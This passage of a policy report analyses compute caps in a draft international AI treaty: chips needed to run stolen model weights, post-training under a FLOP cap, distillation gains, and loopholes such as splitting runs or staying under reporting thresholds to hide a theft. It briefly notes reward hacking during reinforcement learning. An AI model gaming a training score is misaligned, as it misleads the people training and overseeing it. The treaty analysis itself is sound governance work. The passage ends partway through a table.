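| Chip | Tokens per second per chip at 50 per user | Highest rate at any speed per user |
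|---|---|---|
| H100 | 74 | 1,376 |
| H200 | 982 | 2,965 |
| B300 | 1,779 | 15,868 |

The H100 and H200 do arithmetic equally fast, but the H200 handles thirteen times as many tokens when each user must get 50 per second. When speed doesn't matter, it handles only about twice as many. A high-speed test therefore greatly understates how useful older chips are to a thief who can wait for results.

New chips, too, produce less total output when each copy of the model runs faster. In one configuration that SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describes, raising the speed for each user from 25 to 260 tokens per second cut the output per chip from about 5,900 to 200 tokens per second. Each copy then runs about ten times as fast, but each chip runs only about 1/300 as many copies.

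These figures are also likely to go out of date quickly. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) report in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* that better software alone raised the B200's output by about 1.7 times within about six weeks of V4 Pro's release. On AMD's MI355X, which had barely worked at first, output rose more than a hundredfold in under a month. A fixed number of chips can therefore run more copies each year, and an inspector counting hardware would see no change.

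Some headline throughput figures count input as well as output, so they greatly overstate how fast a chip generates text. For example, vLLM (2026) reports up to 130,000 tokens per second per chip for V4 Pro on SemiAnalysis's coding sessions, but the chips had already processed and stored most of the input. The median request in those tests had 88,000 tokens of input and 413 of output. If that ratio is typical, only about one token in 200 is output, or roughly 600 per second. An assessor who put 130,000 into the formula for copies would overestimate the thief's capacity about two hundredfold.

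### How many chips different uses need

The number of copies a thief needs depends on how the thief will use them. The smallest use considered here is a few teams of hackers. There is no published figure for how many agents a state's hackers would run, so we assume ten teams with 100 copies each.

The next case is automating a research programme. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports a useful yardstick: in August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform.

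The largest use is serving a whole economy. This estimate assumes 100 million workers, one in ten of whom has an agent running at any moment. The table shows how many chips each use would need for the model with 100 billion active parameters.

| Use | Copies at once | H800s, short contexts | GB300s, long contexts | H200s, long contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten cyber teams | 1,000 | 50 | 35 | 1,500 |
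| Research programme | 30,000 | 1,500 | 1,100 | 44,000 |
| Whole economy | 10 million | 500,000 | 350,000 | 15 million |

The two smallest numbers are too low in practice, because DeepSeek got its output per chip by running a very large batch on 144 chips, and NVIDIA got its result on a system that links 72. A cyber operation would more realistically need one of these 72-chip systems or about a hundred H800s. This is more than the sixteen H100s that could go undeclared under MIRI's draft, but it is very little for a state.

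The estimate for a research programme could be too high or too low. Agents that wait hours for an experiment to finish need fewer chips than the benchmarks imply, because the benchmarks use pauses of about a second. But the table leaves out the chips needed for the experiments, which could easily outnumber those that run the agents. Anthropic's agents may also generate more than 20 or 30 tokens per second, and its models may be larger or smaller than the hypothetical one.

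### What longer reasoning buys

So far the calculation treats every copy as equally capable. But a model that reasons at length before it answers can often solve problems that it would otherwise get wrong, and every token of reasoning costs as much as a token of the answer. A state with more chips can therefore get better work out of the same weights. The limit is

tasks per day = chips × tokens per second per chip × 86,400 ÷ tokens per task.

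At 397 tokens per second per chip, 1,000 chips generate about 34 billion tokens a day. That is enough for 343,000 tasks a day at 100,000 tokens each, or 3,430 at 10 million. A thief with 10 chips could complete 3,430 tasks a day only by limiting each to 100,000 tokens. Long reasoning also lengthens the context, which reduces the number of copies per chip.

Providers already let customers choose how much reasoning to pay for. Claude Fable 5, for example, has five effort levels, according to *Mythos Begets Fable, Cursor's Composer 2.5, Agents Building Agents*. How much the extra reasoning helps depends on the task and the harness. In ARC Prize's tests of GPT-6 Astra, raising the effort from low to maximum more than tripled the score with the Standard harness but barely changed it with the better harness.

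By Ord's rule of thumb, ten times as much inference compute gives about the same benefit as five times as much pre-training compute, which is roughly a year's growth in the training compute of leading models. A thief with ten times as many chips per task as another thief would therefore get roughly the benefit of a model one year newer.

Chips can also buy repeated attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

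1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success and attempts are independent, at least one of ten will succeed about 10 per cent of the time, and at least one of a hundred about 63 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, since a model tends to repeat its mistakes. Making many attempts also helps only where someone can easily tell which one succeeded. Computer programs that have to pass a test meet this condition, but strategic advice usually doesn't.

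More chips can save time too. At 20 tokens per second, a model takes about 14 hours to generate a million tokens of reasoning. At 260 tokens per second it takes just over an hour, but each chip runs far fewer copies of the model. A state with many chips can use the faster speed for its most urgent problems, while a state with few has to choose between speed and the quality of the answers.

### Whether limits on chips still restrain a thief

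Some of these numbers support the view that limits on chips would still restrain a state with stolen weights. Serving a whole economy takes hundreds of thousands of the newest chips or millions of older ones, which would be hard to hide from inspectors. A state short of chips would also have to run fewer copies of the model or shorten its reasoning, so stolen weights would be worth least to the states with the least hardware.

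The opposing view is that the most dangerous uses need few chips. A thousand copies looking for weaknesses in other countries' computer networks might run on a single 72-chip system. Some evidence also suggests that a few agents can do valuable research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports a case in which nine agents, using 800 hours and about $18,000 of compute, outperformed a week's work by two researchers. This single result on one problem doesn't show that nine agents could run a research programme.

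For cyber operations, the second view is clearly stronger. Having few chips limits how long each copy can reason and how many attempts it can make, but hackers can concentrate their chips on a few important targets. Any limit on chips low enough to prevent this would also prevent much ordinary business use.

The research programme is the hardest case for a treaty because it needs few chips compared with what the leading AI companies own. The 1,500 H800s in the table have less than a thousandth of the computing power that Epoch estimates OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, and even 44,000 H200s have only about 2.5 per cent of it. Under MIRI's draft, a state with a large stock of chips could run the programme in its declared data centres unless inspectors also checked which models the chips were running. Counting chips would restrain the programme only in a state that had few chips, or under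 a treaty that cut everyone's stock far below present levels.

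## Working out how far a stolen model can be improved below a compute cap

A state that can run a stolen model can also train it further. The 10²³ FLOP that MIRI's draft allows for post-training would give a large model about six million practice attempts at tasks, roughly as many as DeepSeek seems to have used for its first reasoning model. The developer of a leading 2026 model has already done this kind of training on a much larger scale, so the stolen model would probably improve less than DeepSeek's did, and mainly in areas the developer had neglected.

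### What further training costs

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both start from a model that has already learned languages, facts and programming, and that earlier training took most of the compute. Epoch AI estimates that pre-training DeepSeek-V3 took about 2.66 million chip-hours on H800s. DeepSeek then used another 147,000 chip-hours, about an eighteenth as much, to turn that base model into R1, its reasoning model.

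Training on a token takes about 6 FLOP per active parameter, compared with 2 for running the model, because the chips also have to work out how to change each weight. In reinforcement learning, the model tries each task several times, and a program or another model scores the attempts. Generating those attempts adds to the cost, so

FLOP ≈ active parameters × (6 × tokens trained on + 2 × tokens generated).

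If the developer trains on everything the model generates, each token costs 8 FLOP per active parameter. For the hypothetical stolen model with 100 billion active parameters, that is 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, and the post-training cap allows

10²³ ÷ (8 × 10¹¹) = 125 billion tokens,

or about 6 million attempts of 20,000 tokens each. The table gives the number of attempts for other sizes of model, and for the 10²² FLOP at which a state must report a run.

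| Active parameters | Attempts within 10²² FLOP | Attempts within 10²³ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 32 billion | 2 million | 20 million |
| 100 billion | 625,000 | 6.3 million |
| 300 billion | 208,000 | 2.1 million |

These numbers somewhat overstate how many attempts fit under the cap. DeepSeek's system also runs each attempt through a frozen copy of the model to help keep training from drifting too far from its starting point. One such pass raises the compute required to 10 FLOP per active parameter and cuts the number of attempts from 6.3 million to 5 million. The formula also ignores the extra arithmetic that long contexts require.

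Fine-tuning alone needs less compute. DeepSeek fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples and went through them two or three times. Real examples are mostly much shorter than the system's limit of 32,768 tokens, but even if every one had been that long, three passes would total 79 billion tokens. Training the hypothetical model on that many tokens would take 4.7 × 10²² FLOP, less than half the cap.

### What DeepSeek gained from reinforcement learning

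DeepSeek reported R1's training costs in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), published in *Nature*. It first trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, which took 512 H800s about 198 hours, or 101,000 chip-hours. It then used R1-Zero's reasoning to help train other models. Preparing fine-tuning data took 5,000 chip-hours, and training R1 itself took 41,000. At $2 per chip-hour, these three steps cost $294,000, excluding earlier experiments on a smaller model.

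Chip-hours are a poor guide to the number of operations. If the chips had worked as efficiently as they did in V3's pre-training, training R1-Zero would have taken about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly more than the cap. But generating text uses only a small part of a chip's arithmetic capacity, so the true figure is probably much lower. DeepSeek used 512 attempts per training step for a smaller, similarly trained model. If R1-Zero's steps were the same size, its roughly 10,000 steps involved about 5 million attempts. At an assumed average of 8,000 tokens per attempt, that comes to 1.2 × 10²² FLOP.

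If this lower estimate is right, R1-Zero is well under the cap, and a state would need much longer to use up its allowance than the draft's chip speeds imply. At R1-Zero's apparent rate, sixteen H800s would take about six years to reach the cap rather than ten weeks, and 1,000 would take about five weeks rather than just over a day. Better software would shorten both times, but an assessor shouldn't assume that a small undeclared cluster can do reinforcement learning as fast as it can do fine-tuning.

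The table compares R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek had made from the same base model with ordinary post-training.

| Benchmark | What it tests | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | School mathematics contest | 39.2% | 79.8% |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming puzzles | 36.2% | 65.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | Doctoral-level science | 59.1% | 71.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software | 42.0% | 49.2% |
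| SimpleQA | Obscure facts | 24.9% | 30.1% |
| IF-Eval | Following format instructions | 86.1% | 83.3% |

R1's gains over V3 are largest where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming puzzles. They are much smaller on real software tasks, which DeepSeek attributes to having very little training data for them. R1 also reasons at much greater length than V3 before it answers, so part of its advantage comes from using more compute at inference.

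Davidson and colleagues argued in 2023, well before R1, that post-training could improve a model substantially with relatively little compute. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* cites them when it lists the effect of post-training compute among the uncertainties of a FLOP limit. The 2023 work predates large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, so it is of little use for estimating how much 10²³ FLOP could improve a model now.

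### What Cursor built on Moonshot's weights

A thief has to improve a model that someone else trained. Cursor, a company that sells a coding tool, did something similar commercially with Composer 2, which it released in March 2026. The launch post didn't mention that Cursor had started from another company's model, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. Moonshot soon confirmed that the base was its open-weight Kimi K2.5, and said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026) that Cursor used the model under an authorised commercial partnership.

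According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor first continued K2.5's pre-training on a large set of data, mostly code, then used reinforcement learning on realistic coding tasks in the same harness that its customers use. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports that Composer 2 scored 61.3 on Cursor's own benchmark, against 44.2 for Cursor's previous model, 58.2 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 63.9 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking. The results don't include unmodified K2.5, so they don't show how much Cursor's training improved it. The next version, Composer 2.5, was built on the same K2.5 weights and came third in an outside test, Artificial Analysis' index of coding agents, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

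Cursor therefore shows that a competent outsider can take another developer's weights and make a specialised model that competes with the leaders. But it seems to have used far more compute than MIRI's draft would allow. A Cursor employee told users that roughly a quarter of the pre-training came with the base model and that Cursor did the rest, The Decoder reports. Suppose that he meant compute, and that Moonshot trained K2.5 on as many tokens as DeepSeek used for V3. K2.5 has 32 billion active parameters, so the base would have taken

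6 × 32 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

and Cursor would have added three times that, or about 8.5 × 10²⁴. That is 85 times the post-training cap. For Composer 2.5, Creeta, in *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend*, cites a Cursor graphic that puts the company's own share at about 85 per cent of the total compute. On the same assumptions, Cursor's training would exceed the cap by a factor of about 160. These are rough figures built on secondhand reports, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of nearly a hundred for Composer 2 to have been legal under the draft.

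Cursor also had advantages in improving K2.5 that don't come with stolen weights, such as records of real coding sessions and the tools to turn them into training tasks. Even so, it says it is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute.

### Where the returns level off

Developers can predict the returns from reinforcement learning to some extent. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 chip-hours on Nvidia GB200s to find out how performance rises with compute. Most of their experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They held back 1,000 problems and regularly had the model try each one sixteen times. The success rate followed an S-shaped curve:

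R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)ᴮ).

Here C is the compute used so far, R₀ is the success rate at the start and A is the ceiling that the model approaches. M is the compute at which it has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. For their best recipe B was about 2, which gives these returns:

| Compute used, as a multiple of M | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
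| 0.5 | 20% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 80% |
| 3 | 90% |
| 10 | 99% |

In the largest experiment, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours, and it closely predicted the results of the next 50,000. Their best recipe had a ceiling of about a 61 per cent success rate. So once training is well past M, even a large increase in compute adds little to the success rate.

The ceiling can be raised, though. Using more precise arithmetic in one part of the model raised it from 52 to 61 per cent, and letting the model reason for longer also raised it. A larger model, with 17 billion active parameters, had a much higher ceiling and surpassed the small model's results using a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. This favours the thief, since a stolen leading model is a better starting point than anything a state could legally train from scratch under the cap. The evidence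 comes from fairly small models and problems with checkable answers, so the numbers may not apply to a leading model or other kinds of work.

But the owner of a leading model has probably already done a lot of reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues note that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3, and that xAI made a similar increase between Grok 3 and Grok 4. If the owner has trained the model to three times M on some kind of task, at most a tenth of the possible gain is left, however much compute the thief has. The cap is also small compared with the compute used to train such models. It equals about 3 per cent of DeepSeek-V3's pre-training compute, but only 0.02 per cent of the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4.

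Further training would therefore help a state most on tasks the owner never trained for, such as work with the state's own equipment, software or records. It would also improve a stolen base model, which hasn't yet had post-training, more than a stolen finished model. The finished model would still be more useful to steal for most purposes, because its owner has already done the post-training.

Reinforcement learning needs a score that the model can't raise by cheating, so compute isn't the only limit on these gains. When DeepSeek used a second model to score how helpful the answers were, the score kept rising while performance on programming contests fell. Cursor had to add penalties during training when its model picked up bad habits, such as leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments. A state that wanted better strategic advice would find it very hard to build a reliable score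 for it, even with more chips.

### New abilities or better use of old ones

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or mostly makes it more reliable at what it could already do. If it mostly improves reliability, the stolen weights largely determine what the thief can achieve, and a cap on post-training matters less.

The training method supports the second view. It compares several attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing from a task on which every attempt fails. If a model succeeds once in a hundred tries, a group of sixteen attempts has about a 15 per cent chance of containing a success. If it succeeds once in ten thousand tries, the chance is only 0.16 per cent, and nearly all the compute spent on that task is wasted. DeepSeek credits the base model, which had seen a lot of mathematics and code, with producing plausible solutions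 from which reinforcement learning could pick out the good ones. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* cites several papers that argue for this view and find that training often raises the average score without much improving the best result out of many attempts.

Cursor, however, found that Composer 2's average score and its best result out of several attempts both rose during reinforcement learning. The company takes this to mean that the model was solving problems it couldn't solve before. Khatri and colleagues describe another experiment, ProRL, in which researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 16,000 chip-hours and reported solution strategies that the base model didn't have.

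Neither result settles the matter. A model that solves a problem once in ten thousand tries will almost never solve it in a test with a few dozen attempts. If training raises its chance to one in fifty, the ability looks new even though the model already had it in a weak form. The papers on the other side may have studied training runs too short to produce anything new. Perhaps the best explanation of the evidence is that training builds on what the model can occasionally do, so that success at one level of difficulty makes the next level trainable. If so, the starting model still matters a great deal. Cursor's own tests fit this. Cursor gave a smaller model three different amounts of extra pre-training on code, followed by identical reinforcement learning, and the versions that predicted code better beforehand earned higher rewards afterwards.

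The distinction matters less to an assessor than to a researcher. Suppose training raises the chance of success on some task from 1 per cent to 50 per cent. Without the training, a state would need 69 attempts to have an even chance of at least one success, and someone would have to recognise which attempt had worked. If that is easy to check, the training saves inference that a state with enough chips could have run anyway. But when checking is hard, the training makes the model usable for work it couldn't be trusted with before, which is in practice a new capability.

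### Whether to count the original training

A treaty has to specify whether a stolen model's original training counts towards the cap. If it does, a model trained with as much compute as Grok 4 is already about 5,000 times over the post-training cap, and nobody may train it further. If it doesn't, the thief starts with a fully trained model and may still use compute up to the full cap to improve it.

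MIRI's draft does not count the original training compute of models that existed before the agreement, since it aims only to prevent large modifications of them. Counting it would make it illegal for a hospital to adapt an old open-weight model to its own records, however little compute the hospital used. The separate cap of 10²³ FLOP on modifications is a reasonable compromise for models that anyone may lawfully hold.

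The case for a fresh allowance is much weaker when the weights are stolen. A treaty could ban training a model taken without its owner's consent, which would set the allowance at zero. The ban would be hard to enforce, but the draft's existing reporting duties would already make it awkward for a thief to train openly. Any state that reports a run above 10²² FLOP must supply the training code and data, and the treaty's technical body can demand copies of the model. The body must also share information about declared runs with the United States and China, so either might recognise its own stolen model. To keep the theft secret while obeying the reporting rule, a thief would have to stay below 10²² FLOP, or about 625,000 attempts on the hypothetical model.

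### Adding up separate runs

The draft's post-training cap applies to "post-training runs", and the definition doesn't cover how to treat several runs on the same model. Read literally, the cap would allow ten successive runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP, for a total nine times the cap. Runs below 10²² FLOP wouldn't even need to be reported. Scher and colleagues can't intend this, since they want to prevent large modifications and elsewhere describe the limits as applying to total training FLOP. But a state accused of a violation would rely on the literal wording, so the treaty should explicitly address repeated runs.

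The simplest repair is a running total that stays with the weights:

total for a model = total for the model it started from + compute of the new run.

A model's total training compute starts at zero if the model is older than the agreement, and no model's total may exceed 10²³ FLOP. The total doesn't reset when the weights change hands, so several companies or states can't each claim a full allowance on the same model. If a developer combines two trained models into one, their totals are added, with any shared training history counted once. Anyone who receives the weights must also receive the record of compute used, which is one use for the registry of models that Harack and colleagues propose.

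Keeping a running total creates work for people who pose no threat. Users of open-weight models often make small changes to versions that others have already changed, and few record the compute they use. An exemption for runs below, say, 10²⁰ FLOP would cover most of these changes, and a state would need a thousand exempt runs to use up the cap. The exemption should not apply to a series of runs that one organisation plans together.

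The rule also has to specify which computation counts toward a model's total. Training R1 itself took 41,000 chip-hours, but the whole project took 147,000, mostly for R1-Zero. Because the two models have separate weights, a total that followed only the weights would leave out R1-Zero's training, even though R1 benefited from it. Counting helper models is fairer but requires inspectors to know much more about how a developer works. MIRI's draft includes large searches over training settings in its definition of a training run, but it doesn't say which model's total they count toward.

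The compute a model uses to generate attempts for its own training should also count toward the cap. The draft's definition of a training run covers reinforcement learning, but it refers to a process that "optimizes an AI's parameters", and a state could argue that generating text doesn't do this. Under the formula above, excluding this compute would raise the allowance by a third, from 125 billion tokens to 167 billion. The draft is clearer that developers can't lower their count by using less precise arithmetic, because it counts either the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

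Even a well-designed cumulative cap would let a state build many specialist models from one stolen model if it applied to each branch separately. Ten institutes could each use 10²³ FLOP to train the stolen model for a different field, and every resulting model would comply. A limit on the total compute for all of a model's descendants would prevent this, but thousands of unrelated users of a popular open-weight model would then have to share one small allowance. It makes more sense to apply such a limit to each state's own programmes than to everyone who uses the model.

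Scher and colleagues also worry that someone will invent a method that makes much better use of fine-tuning compute, which would make a limit of 10²³ FLOP too high. Their draft restricts research into such methods, and it lets the head of the technical body change the thresholds immediately for up to thirty days when waiting would be dangerous. After that, the change needs the approval of both the United States and China. This provision is sensible because the evidence on post-training is changing faster than states can renegotiate a treaty.

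All of these rules need better records than a cap on large training runs does. At a site with 1,000 H100s, a verifier must account for 61 per cent of the chips' time over thirty days under the training cap, and 96 per cent under the post-training cap. If the post-training cap covers everything done to a model over a year, the share is 99.7 per cent. Scher and Thiergart anticipated in 2024 that agreements might one day have to focus on post-training or inference instead of pre-training. Reinforcement learning makes that harder because it consists largely of inference, so it is difficult to tell apart from ordinary use of the model.

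## Measuring how much capability distillation transfers

A state without stolen weights can still train a model on the answers of a rival's model. In the clearest published comparison, a student model that copied its teacher's reasoning closed between 43 and 78 per cent of the gap that reinforcement learning alone had left. The copying took very little compute, but the student had to start from a capable base model, and training one takes more than a hundred times as much compute as the copying. A compute cap therefore still limits distillation, unless the state already has such a base model.

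### What the student copies

Developers distil models in several ways, and someone who can only send queries to a provider can't use all of them.

The oldest method copies probabilities. At each step a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and then picks one. In the method that Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues described in 2015, the student learns to match the teacher's whole list. For language models this means reducing, at each position in the text,

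loss = − Σ p(v) × log q(v),

where p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, q(v) is the student's, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. If the teacher gives one word 70 per cent and another 25 per cent, the student learns both numbers.

Providers usually return only text. *SODA* (2026), which proposes a distillation method for this situation, treats the lack of probabilities and internal data as the practical reality with models such as GPT-5 and Claude. A customer sees only the token that the teacher picked, so the loss at each position shrinks to

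loss = − log q(token the teacher wrote).

Ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's text remains the standard way to distil a closed model. Each token carries less information about the teacher than the probabilities it was sampled from, so the student generally needs more text to learn the same thing. A thief who holds the weights can read these probabilities directly, which makes a stolen model a better teacher than the same model behind a provider's service.

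The text can be a bare answer, an answer with a summary of the reasoning, or the full reasoning. Providers of leading models often hide the full reasoning, so their customers normally get only the first two.

A student that copies the teacher's text practises on solutions it wouldn't have written, and never learns to recover from its own mistakes. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores it, usually token by token, which again requires the teacher's probabilities. *SODA* describes generative adversarial distillation, which uses adversarial training to let the student learn from its own text when the teacher supplies only answers, not probabilities.

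The teacher can also set or mark tasks for the student's reinforcement learning. This needs only text, so query access is enough. DeepSeek did something similar with its own models when it used DeepSeek-V3 to mark some of the solutions it was collecting for R1's training. A mark is much shorter than a worked solution, so counting the tokens a developer obtained would understate this help. With this method, most of the compute goes into the student's own attempts, which count towards a cap.

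### What students gained from copied reasoning

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the preprint of DeepSeek's *Nature* paper, compares distillation with reinforcement learning on the same base model, Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters. DeepSeek trained one copy with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science problems. It fine-tuned the other on about 800,000 examples produced with R1, without any reinforcement learning. The last column is the distilled model's lead over the reinforcement learning model, as a share of R1's lead over that model.

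| Benchmark | Reinforcement learning only | Distilled from R1 | R1 itself | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (school mathematics contest) | 47.0% | 72.6% | 79.8% | 78% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming puzzles) | 40.2% | 57.2% | 65.9% | 66% |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 91.6% | 94.3% | 97.3% | 47% |
| GPQA Diamond (doctoral-level science) | 55.0% | 62.1% | 71.5% | 43% |

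Training the distilled model probably took less compute as well. Its examples averaged 5,355 tokens, so three passes through them used about 13 billion tokens, or 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. Training the other copy involved about 5 million attempts at problems, which at an assumed 8,000 tokens each took about 10²² FLOP, four times as much. MIRI's draft would not require a state to report the distillation run.

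DeepSeek distilled its own model, which made the test easier than distilling a rival's. It had R1's full reasoning, and for the reasoning problems it kept only correct solutions. It may also have put less effort into tuning reinforcement learning for a small model than another developer would. But DeepSeek expects that reinforcement learning after the distillation would have raised the student's scores substantially, so the table doesn't show the highest scores a student could reach.

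Larger students scored higher on AIME, but the gains shrank as size increased. Students with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters scored 28.9, 55.5, 69.7 and 72.6 per cent. The 7-billion-parameter student beat the much larger model trained only with reinforcement learning, but it had started from a version of Qwen specialised in mathematics. On GPQA it scored 49.1 per cent, below the larger model's 55.0 per cent.

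In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that far fewer examples could produce much of the gain. They collected 59,000 questions, had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking Experimental write out its reasoning on each, and chose 1,000 for difficulty, variety and quality. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these examples took 26 minutes on sixteen H100s, which is few enough chips to go undeclared under MIRI's draft. The run used about 10¹⁹ FLOP, a thousandth of the amount a state would have to report.

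The student's AIME score rose from 26.7 to 50.0 per cent. It reached 56.7 per cent when the researchers made the student keep reasoning by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. They measured the teacher at 60.0 per cent. AIME has only 30 problems, so the student went from 8 correct answers to 17, one fewer than the teacher. A gap that small on a test this short can't show that the two were equally capable.

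The 1,000 examples probably taught the student to reason at length, which let it use knowledge it already had, rather than teaching it much new mathematics. Only 53.6 per cent of the solutions were correct, and training on the full 59,000 examples brought no substantial further gain. Qwen2.5's pre-training data may also have included text written by reasoning models. DeepSeek seems to have had a similar concern, because it ran a separate reinforcement learning experiment on an older Qwen model to be sure that the base model had not been trained on such text.

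More examples do help when the teacher is better. Muennighoff and colleagues list scores of 63.3 per cent on AIME and 58.1 per cent on GPQA for Bespoke-32B, which was trained on 17,000 examples from R1. DeepSeek's student, trained on 47 times as many examples, scored about nine points higher on AIME and four points higher on GPQA. The two projects differed in other ways too, but the comparison suggests that a provider can't prevent most of the transfer just by limiting copying to tens of thousands of answers.

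### Where copying falls short

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, describes distillation as passing capabilities to smaller models "with minimal performance loss". This description fits the AIME results better than the results on science questions, and it is doubtful as a general claim.

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters liked the results, but the models had picked up ChatGPT's style more than its abilities and improved little on tasks that the examples didn't cover. Since then, base models have become much stronger, and developers have started to copy worked reasoning instead of conversational answers. The 2023 result is therefore a poor forecast of what distillation can do on mathematics or code,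 but its warning against judging a distilled model by how its answers sound still applies.

*The Distillation Game* (2026) reports a May 2026 experiment that used current commercial models as teachers for a weak student, Meta's Llama-3.2 with 3 billion parameters. The paper gives the student's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems.

| What the student trained on | GSM8K | MATH |
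|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.76% | 1.01% |
| Questions and answers only | 3.43% | 11.25% |
| Reasoning from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.75% | 12.09% |
| Reasoning from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.78% | 14.83% |
| Reasoning from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.57% | 16.33% |

The untrained student scored below 1 per cent on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, probably because its answers weren't in a form the test could read, so some of its later gain came from a change of format. On the harder problems, copied reasoning added one to five points to the gain from plain questions and answers. A student this small seems unable to use a good explanation of a hard problem. In the same experiment, summaries of the reasoning produced a smaller gain than the full text, but still a real one, so hiding the full reasoning weakens distillation without stopping it.

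*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) describes another experiment in which the student's size limited what it learned. The teacher was a model inside a scaffold, a harness that calls the model many times on one problem, here in a branching tree of between 3 and 85 calls. More calls nearly always made the teacher better, but a student with 1.7 billion parameters did not clearly improve when it learned from the better teachers. The researchers varied the mix of examples and the length of training, and tried adjusting more of the student's weights, but the student always stayed below the teacher. A student with 4 billion parameters outperformed the teacher. So a state that copies answers from a rival's model in an elaborate harness may also get some of the harness's benefit, if its own base model is large enough.

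*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds* tested skill at a task, but facts may transfer differently. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) tests the two separately, using invented material. The researchers first trained a student to recall one set of facts and chain them in sequence, then made specialised teachers from that student. With Qwen3-4B as the base, one teacher recalled a further set of facts perfectly but solved only 0.6 per cent of problems with branching chains, while another solved all the branching problems but recalled none of the new facts. Training the student on its own text, scored by a teacher, transferred the skill but not the facts. The likely reason is that a student never writes down a fact it hasn't learned, so the teacher's scores can't reinforce it.

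Training the student on the teacher's own text avoids this obstacle, since the text contains the facts. But it transfers only the facts that somebody asked about, and no list of questions can cover all the obscure facts a leading model learns in pre-training. For most military or scientific uses, a state could fill that gap with its own documents and a search tool, so the student's missing facts do less to protect the compute limits than its smaller size does.

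### Whether a student can pass its teacher

A student can outperform its teacher if it also learns from something other than the teacher's typical answer. The easiest way is for the developer to ask the teacher for many solutions to each problem and keep only the correct ones, so that the student learns from better work than the teacher normally produces. R1, for example, solved 79.8 per cent of AIME problems on a single attempt, but found at least one correct solution to 90 per cent of them when given 64 attempts at each. This method works only where someone can check the answers.

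A student can also outscore its teacher by using more inference compute. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student scored 83.3 per cent on AIME when it took the most common answer from 64 attempts, which beats R1's score from a single attempt. R1 scored 86.7 per cent with the same voting method, so the student had beaten R1 only by using more compute.

A student may also start from a stronger base model than the teacher's, as the 4-billion-parameter model in the scaffold experiment may have done, or continue with reinforcement learning after distillation. R1 took the second route, with R1-Zero as one of its teachers. It scored 65.9 per cent on LiveCodeBench against R1-Zero's 50.0, but did slightly worse on GPQA. When a teacher only marks work, its ability does not firmly limit the student's either, because checking a solution is often easier than finding one.

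DeepSeek concluded from its experiments that distillation is economical and effective, but that going beyond present abilities may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. Both take compute that a treaty's cap would restrict. A state that obeys the cap could use distillation to nearly match a rival's model, and might surpass it in a few areas where answers are easy to check, but it would struggle to surpass a leading model overall.

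### The compute a student needs

The alleged scale of distillation from Anthropic's Claude models gives a basis for a calculation. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from a Washington think tank, adds up Anthropic's published claims to at least 44.8 million exchanges by four Chinese companies. SCSP presents the figure as a provider's allegation that nobody has independently verified. At an assumed 2,000 tokens of usable text per exchange, they come to

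44.8 million × 2,000 ≈ 9 × 10¹⁰ tokens.

At 6 FLOP per active parameter for each token, a student with DeepSeek-V3's 37 billion active parameters needs

6 × 37 billion × 9 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 2 × 10²² FLOP

to go through all of the text once. DeepSeek pre-trained V3's base on 14.8 trillion tokens, which by the same formula took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The distillation is about 0.6 per cent of that. The table repeats the sum for other amounts of text, including the nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude that Anthropic linked to suspected distillation in September 2026, according to cash.ch's *US-Embargo wirft China bei KI-Entwicklung offenbar zurück*, a German-language Reuters report.

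| Text | Tokens | FLOP for one pass | Share of the base |
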